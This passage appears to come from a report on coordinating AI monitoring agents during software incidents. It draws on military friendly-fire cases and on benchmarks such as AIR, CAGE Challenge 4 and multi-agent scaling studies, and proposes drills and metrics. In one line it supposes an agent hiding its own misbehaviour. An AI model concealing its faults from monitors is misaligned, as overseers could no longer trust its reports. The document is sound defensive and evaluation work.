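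The board recommended giving operators more control, though it accepted that a heavy missile attack would need a largely automatic system. Operators also need practice to take control back. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had left operators without some of the skills needed to track all the aircraft around them. The Army also called for a way for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

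### What to copy, and what to leave

Filtering works well for automated monitors too, because duplicate reports cause much the same trouble in an incident record as on a plotting table. But the filter should keep the original reports, because the captain of the Vincennes received conclusions without the altitude readings that contradicted them. Software can take milliseconds to check every claim in a summary against the latest measurements, which a busy officer couldn't do. It should do this at least when a new report arrives just before a severe action and makes that action look more urgent.

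The lesson about identifiers also applies to software, which can avoid the shortage of numbers that encouraged reuse. The ships' data link had only a few thousand four-digit track numbers. A random 128-bit identifier has more than 10³⁸ possible values, so the company never needs to use one twice. When two records merge, the old identifier should lead to the surviving record, so that a question about 4474 would have returned the details of 4131. Each reply should also repeat what it refers to, since "4474, 110 miles away, descending" would have exposed the mistake at once.

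The company should assign roles before an incident, as Fighter Command did. The adviser on the USS Vincennes was too busy with other jobs to check the report that the decision partly depended on. A monitor that verifies evidence shouldn't also relay it, and a person who approves an action should receive some evidence that didn't come from whoever proposed it.

The coordinator should never treat silence as agreement, hostility or safety. Sides's silence hid a correct objection, and the Tornado's silence made the aircraft look hostile. Before taking a severe action, the coordinator could ask a few monitors with different evidence to answer "agree", "disagree" or "cannot tell" within a second. If a monitor doesn't reply, the coordinator should record its view as unknown.

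The military problem of travel time doesn't apply to automated responses. A fighter in 1940 often needed more than ten minutes to take off and climb to the raiders' height, so controllers had to commit squadrons before they were sure of the target. An order to the account service arrives in milliseconds, so the company can use nearly all the available time to gather evidence. If an incident needs a person, however, that person may take as long to respond as a squadron did.

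Monitors are also less scarce than fighter pilots were. Training a pilot took months, whereas a company with spare computing power can start another hundred monitors in seconds. But the account service may still be the only system that can stop the failure, and new monitors don't automatically have permission to read the right logs.

Military units had separate crews, who might notice different things. This helped on USS Sides, whose captain reached the right conclusion from a similar radar picture, but not in Iraq, where operators in three places made the same mistake. Copies of one monitor start out even less independent, so the company should use them to search and clean machines, not to judge whether an incident is real.

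A missile strike is irreversible, so the caution that was missing in 1988 and 2003 applies only to monitors' actions that are also irreversible, such as wiping a machine.

| Case | What units shared | Delay | Who decided | Who responded | How it failed | Use for software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowding system | Filtered positions | About 4 min | Controllers, then pilots | Squadrons in reach | Friendly fighters looked like raiders | Copy the filter and roles |
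| Fire direction centre | Target position | Usually minutes | The centre | Batteries in range | One wrong position misdirects all guns | Copy for simultaneous actions |
| Wolf packs | Convoy's position and course | Hours | Headquarters ashore | Nearby boats | Radio traffic exposed them | Hide the response from intruders |
| CEC | Radar measurements | Under 1 s | Ships' captains | Ships able to fire | Software faults | Copy where units and clocks match |
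| Vincennes | Tracks and spoken reports | Seconds | Captain, with approval | The ship itself | False reports, unspoken doubts | Check raw data, ask for dissent |
| Patriot, Tornado | Almost nothing | No wider picture in time | The battery | The same battery | Broad criteria, no IFF reply | Don't treat silence as proof |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Matching verdicts | Seconds | Command centre | Patriot batteries | Shared mistake | Seek different evidence |

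## Testing whether the coordination works

The data tapes from the USS Vincennes let investigators compare what the crew believed with what the airliner had done. The invented company needs a similar record of its own responses. It can get one without waiting for a real incident by planting a harmless fault and timing what happens.

### What to measure

The main measure is the time from the start of the failure to its containment. After a real incident, someone has to reconstruct when the failure began, but in a drill the testers know because they started it. They should also time each step to see where the response exceeds the time budget.

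The company should report the median and 95th percentile of containment time rather than the average, which hides the slow responses that do the most damage. Suppose it runs 100 drills, and containment takes 15 minutes in 90 of them and an hour in the other ten, because nobody answers the page. The median is 15 minutes and the 95th percentile is an hour. The average is 19.5 minutes, in which the clean-up process would reach about 15 machines. But in an hour it would reach about 3,400, so the average damage over the 100 drills is about 350 machines.

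A few drills can easily miss the slow cases. With 20 drills, there is a 36% chance that all of them finish faster than the true 95th-percentile time (0.95²⁰). It takes 59 drills to bring that chance below 5%.

The company should count orders and completed actions separately. If five monitors order the same suspension, four of the orders are duplicates. If the coordinator gives ten orders and responders carry out six, the four uncompleted orders probably matter more than any duplicates.

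Harm from wrong actions needs its own measure, such as how many legitimate jobs were stopped and for how long. *OpenSec* (2026), a test of AI agents that respond to security incidents, records how often an agent contains anything, how often it contains the wrong thing, and the ratio of wrong containment actions to right ones. Interpreting the last two figures requires the first, because an agent that never acts makes no wrong containments. *OpenSec* also records how many steps an agent takes before its first containment action. It treats a higher number as a sign of more investigation, but for a company with a deadline it may be a sign of delay.

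Testers can count the coverage lost on other machines during an incident response in machine-minutes. If 20 monitors each leave 20 machines unwatched for ten minutes, the company loses 4,000 machine-minutes of monitoring. To check whether other monitors have taken over, testers can place a harmless test file on one of those machines and see whether a monitor reports it.

A fast response may also destroy evidence. Sleeba and Nath (2026), in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, argue that existing tests of AI in cybersecurity neglect the first hour of an incident and the preservation of evidence. They are writing about police officers, but the company could test whether its own response preserves evidence by asking an investigator who didn't plan the drill to reconstruct the fault's path from the evidence left afterward.

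### A drill in five parts

The planted fault can be a script that copies itself between machines, as the clean-up process did, but writes a marker file instead of deleting anything. It should check a list of permitted machines before each copy and stop at a fixed time whatever happens. The testers also need their own record of where it is running and a separate way to stop it.

1. Plant the script on one machine at the fifth site. The response has failed if any copy is still running after the coordinator records the incident as contained, even if every step met its time.
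2. Plant it again and cut the fifth site's link to the other nine. Monitors there should limit log-ons on their own machines without asking. It is a failure if they wait for an order that can't arrive, or if their delayed alerts open a second record of the same incident when the link returns.
3. Freeze the coordinator for twenty seconds just after it orders the suspension. The voting servers should choose a replacement that has the order in its log. The signs of failure are that the account service obeys both coordinators, or that a task assigned before the freeze no longer has an owner.
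4. With no fault planted, send a correctly signed alert that blames the payroll account. It is a failure if the account service suspends that account, or if monitors are still searching for copies long after the evidence has cleared it.
5. Start a second, different fault at the eighth site while responders are busy with the first. It is a failure if containing it takes much longer than when it occurs alone, or if the coordinator merges the two records and closes them together.

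The false alert has a precedent in an earlier contest for automated network defenders. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes an attacker called Sleep that does nothing, which the organisers included to test whether a defender could tell that there was no threat.

The company should first introduce these problems one at a time, since otherwise it won't know which one caused a delay. Later drills should combine them, because real failures also coincide, as when FirstEnergy lost its alarms and its power lines on the same afternoon. Some drills should come at night and without warning, or the results will overstate how quickly people answer.

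### How long one AI agent takes

Few studies time the separate stages of an AI agent's response. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) timed them for three agents built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. One agent wrote and ran code, one handled household objects in a simulation, and one used a web browser.

AIR is software that runs after each of the agent's actions. If the agent has used a tool that a rule covers, the agent checks whether an incident has occurred, such as a sensitive file copied to an unprotected folder. If so, it contains and repairs the damage where it can and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule, called a guardrail, to block similar plans in future.

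| Agent | Check (s) | Response (s) | Creating the guardrail (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Household | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
| Browser | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

Checking and responding together took 17 to 38 seconds, compared with the 240 seconds that the invented time budget allows for confirmation and action. Creating the guardrail takes longer, but the agent does this after containment, so it doesn't delay the response. However, AIR's checks made the household and browser agents take 40–44% longer on safe tasks.

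AIR detected all 143 incidents that the household agent caused and 44 of the browser agent's 47. It raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although that result is also consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. The browser agent failed to complete 27 of its 35 safe tasks for other reasons, which makes those tasks a weaker test for false alarms.

The detection rates apply to faults that someone had foreseen, because the researchers wrote AIR's rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, AIR detected between 85% and 96% of incidents, depending on the agent. Some of those rules called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

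Each agent also dealt with its own incident. This is reasonable for an honest mistake, but an agent hiding its misbehaviour can't be trusted to report it. No agent had to share an alert, wait for someone else's decision or assign a task, so the times leave out three of the six steps in the company's budget.

Planning a response to an attack on a network can take much longer. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026), an AI agent that simulates the effects of possible actions took an average of 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan. In that time, the number of machines affected by the clean-up process would grow 16-fold.

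### Defenders with eight-bit messages

CAGE Challenge 4, released in February 2024, has several agents defend one simulated company network. According to *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024), there are five defenders. Two networks have two each, one per security zone, and the fifth defender protects the headquarters. The attacker always keeps a foothold in a contractor's network and can also get in when a simulated user opens a phishing email. Defenders lose points when users can't do their work. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that the challenge has three phases with different limits on communication between zones, so defenders have to keep changing which connections they block.

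The defenders can warn each other with eight-bit messages, which can have only 256 values. The invented company would need 15 bits just to identify one of its 20,000 machines. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), defenders set up decoys and used the messages to identify any machine from another part of the network that connected to a decoy. This worked somewhat better than sending no messages.

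The standard attacker mostly stays in the part of the network it has already entered, so each defender can do well alone. A good score against it is therefore weak evidence that the defenders coordinated and communicated, even though Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group says the challenge requires both. To test the defenders' messages, the researchers had to change the attacker so that it scanned other parts of the network half the time.

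Simple rules also did well. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that its defender, which learned by trial and error, finished fifth, behind four entries that relied on hand-written rules.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator discards an order without an error message if the defender receiving it is still busy with an earlier action. Actions take several steps, and restoring a machine takes five. If the discarded order was to restore a machine, the simulator still deducts a point.

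Rice and colleagues measured the effect by adding a supervisor that had accurate information about which machines the attacker controlled and ordered defenders to restore them. They tested it with two published teams of defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against an attacker more destructive than the standard one. When the supervisor gave orders at any time, KEEP carried out 60.5% of them and H-MARL Expert 35.8%. When it waited until a defender was free, both carried out about 99%. Waiting reduced losses by about 173 points a run for KEEP, which had lost 1,116 without a supervisor, and by about 316 for H-MARL Expert, which had lost 843.

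The lost orders had also misled the researchers into concluding that H-MARL Expert was harder to direct than KEEP. At first, the supervisor recovered 49% of the extra loss that the destructive attacker caused KEEP, but only 14% of the extra loss it caused H-MARL Expert. Once the supervisor waited, it recovered 59% and 67% respectively, too close to establish which team was easier to direct. A company that logged only its coordinator's orders could make the same mistake when comparing two groups of monitors.

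Chance affects the scores too, because the defenders choose some of their actions at random. Rice and colleagues found that the same defenders, tested twice on the same 100 scenarios, could get average scores up to 14.9 points apart. The top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart.

### Whether adding agents helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single AI agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and software joins their answers. A centralised team has a coordinating agent, a decentralised team debates, and a hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets agents message each other directly. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and type of task, and gave each arrangement the same tools and total computing budget.

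The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Finding the cause of the clean-up failure is more like the financial task, since agents can read the scheduler's log, the account records and the affected files in parallel. Carrying out a containment plan is more like the planning task, because the steps must be done in the right order.

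| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns of reasoning | Error amplification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The error amplification figure of 17 for independent teams is an estimate, based on the agents' working records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. These teams can't have failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already failed 53.4% of its tasks. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was at most about 1.3.

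*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if agents make errors independently and one uncorrected error spoils the result, a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent. Coordination that catches errors may still be worthwhile, but Kim and colleagues found no significant link between error amplification and success after controlling for other differences between the arrangements.

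The number of turns matters more to a company with a deadline. Centralised teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent and completed about the same share of tasks. Kim and colleagues counted turns rather than seconds, so the delay might be smaller when agents work in parallel. In tests with up to nine agents, performance with one Google model peaked at seven agents and then fell, much as the scalability formula predicts.

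The study's best-supported finding was that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Newer models can do more alone, so teams may now help with fewer tasks.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares coordinated agents with independent ones. Anthropic gave 45 agents their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. In a separate test, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. The coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

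That is about three times as many vulnerabilities per token, but roughly half of the 266 were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The coordinated agents found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found. A company looking for the cause of an incident might therefore assign some monitors to fixed areas and let others follow leads.

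In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson also concludes that the two methods find similar numbers of vulnerabilities for the same number of tokens. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, because attackers working in parallel can do more before defenders respond. The experiment didn't test this, since the code stayed the same while the agents searched it.

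Another of Anthropic's experiments is closer to incident response because it split the evidence among the agents. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had information that pointed to the right one. Groups built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups built on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

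The company could add a similar test to its drill. Suppose ten monitors see traffic that looks like an attack from outside, and one of them also has the scheduler's log, which shows an internal job. If the incident record still blames an outside attacker after all ten have reported, sharing the alerts hasn't been enough.

Agents can also overload the systems they share. When Anthropic had agents compete for limited capacity to run jobs, the agents sent 2.4 million requests in one run and got 117 jobs accepted. A drill that counted only accepted jobs would miss almost all of that traffic.

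### What a convincing trial would need

Newer tests cover parts of the drill. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) mentions NetMoniAI, a network-monitoring system whose developers measured how long detection took when links between machines worked poorly. Sleeba and Nath describe AutoBnB-RAG, in which AI agents led by an "Incident Captain" respond to simulated incidents. Access to reference material raised the team's win rate by 20 to 30 percentage points, but this mostly shows the value of the material, since a single responder might also have benefited from it.

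Anthropic's 45 agents searched code rather than stopping a failure, and its larger teams, of up to 80 agents, built a computer game. CAGE Challenge 4 has defenders acting against an attacker, but only five of them, on a simulated network. AIR's rules covered faults that its designers already knew about. In each case, one research team controlled all the agents, but the longest delays in the July 2026 incident happened because people didn't know what another team or company had found.

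A convincing trial would use several hundred monitors on a working copy of a real network, with ordinary traffic and some faulty logs. People outside the project would choose the faults and keep them secret from the monitors' designers. At least two organisations would take part, each with its own logs and authority to act, so that responders would have to work out whom to ask.

The trial should compare the coordinated monitors with the same monitors working separately and with a simple coordinator that follows hand-written rules. Each arrangement needs the same amount of computing power, because otherwise a better result might come only from using more of it.

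A test would also need many runs. Suppose one incident in ten currently takes more than an hour to contain, and a new arrangement would halve that share. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there, researchers would need about 435 runs of each arrangement. If runs averaged twenty minutes, comparing the two arrangements would take about twelve days of continuous testing.

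The researchers should publish every containment time, with records of what the monitors reported, what the coordinator ordered, what responders did and what was actually happening on the network. They should also repeat the trial with monitors built on models from different families, which Anderson recommends for monitoring in general. If the slowest responses get much faster, the monitors' shared mistakes probably contributed to the earlier delays.
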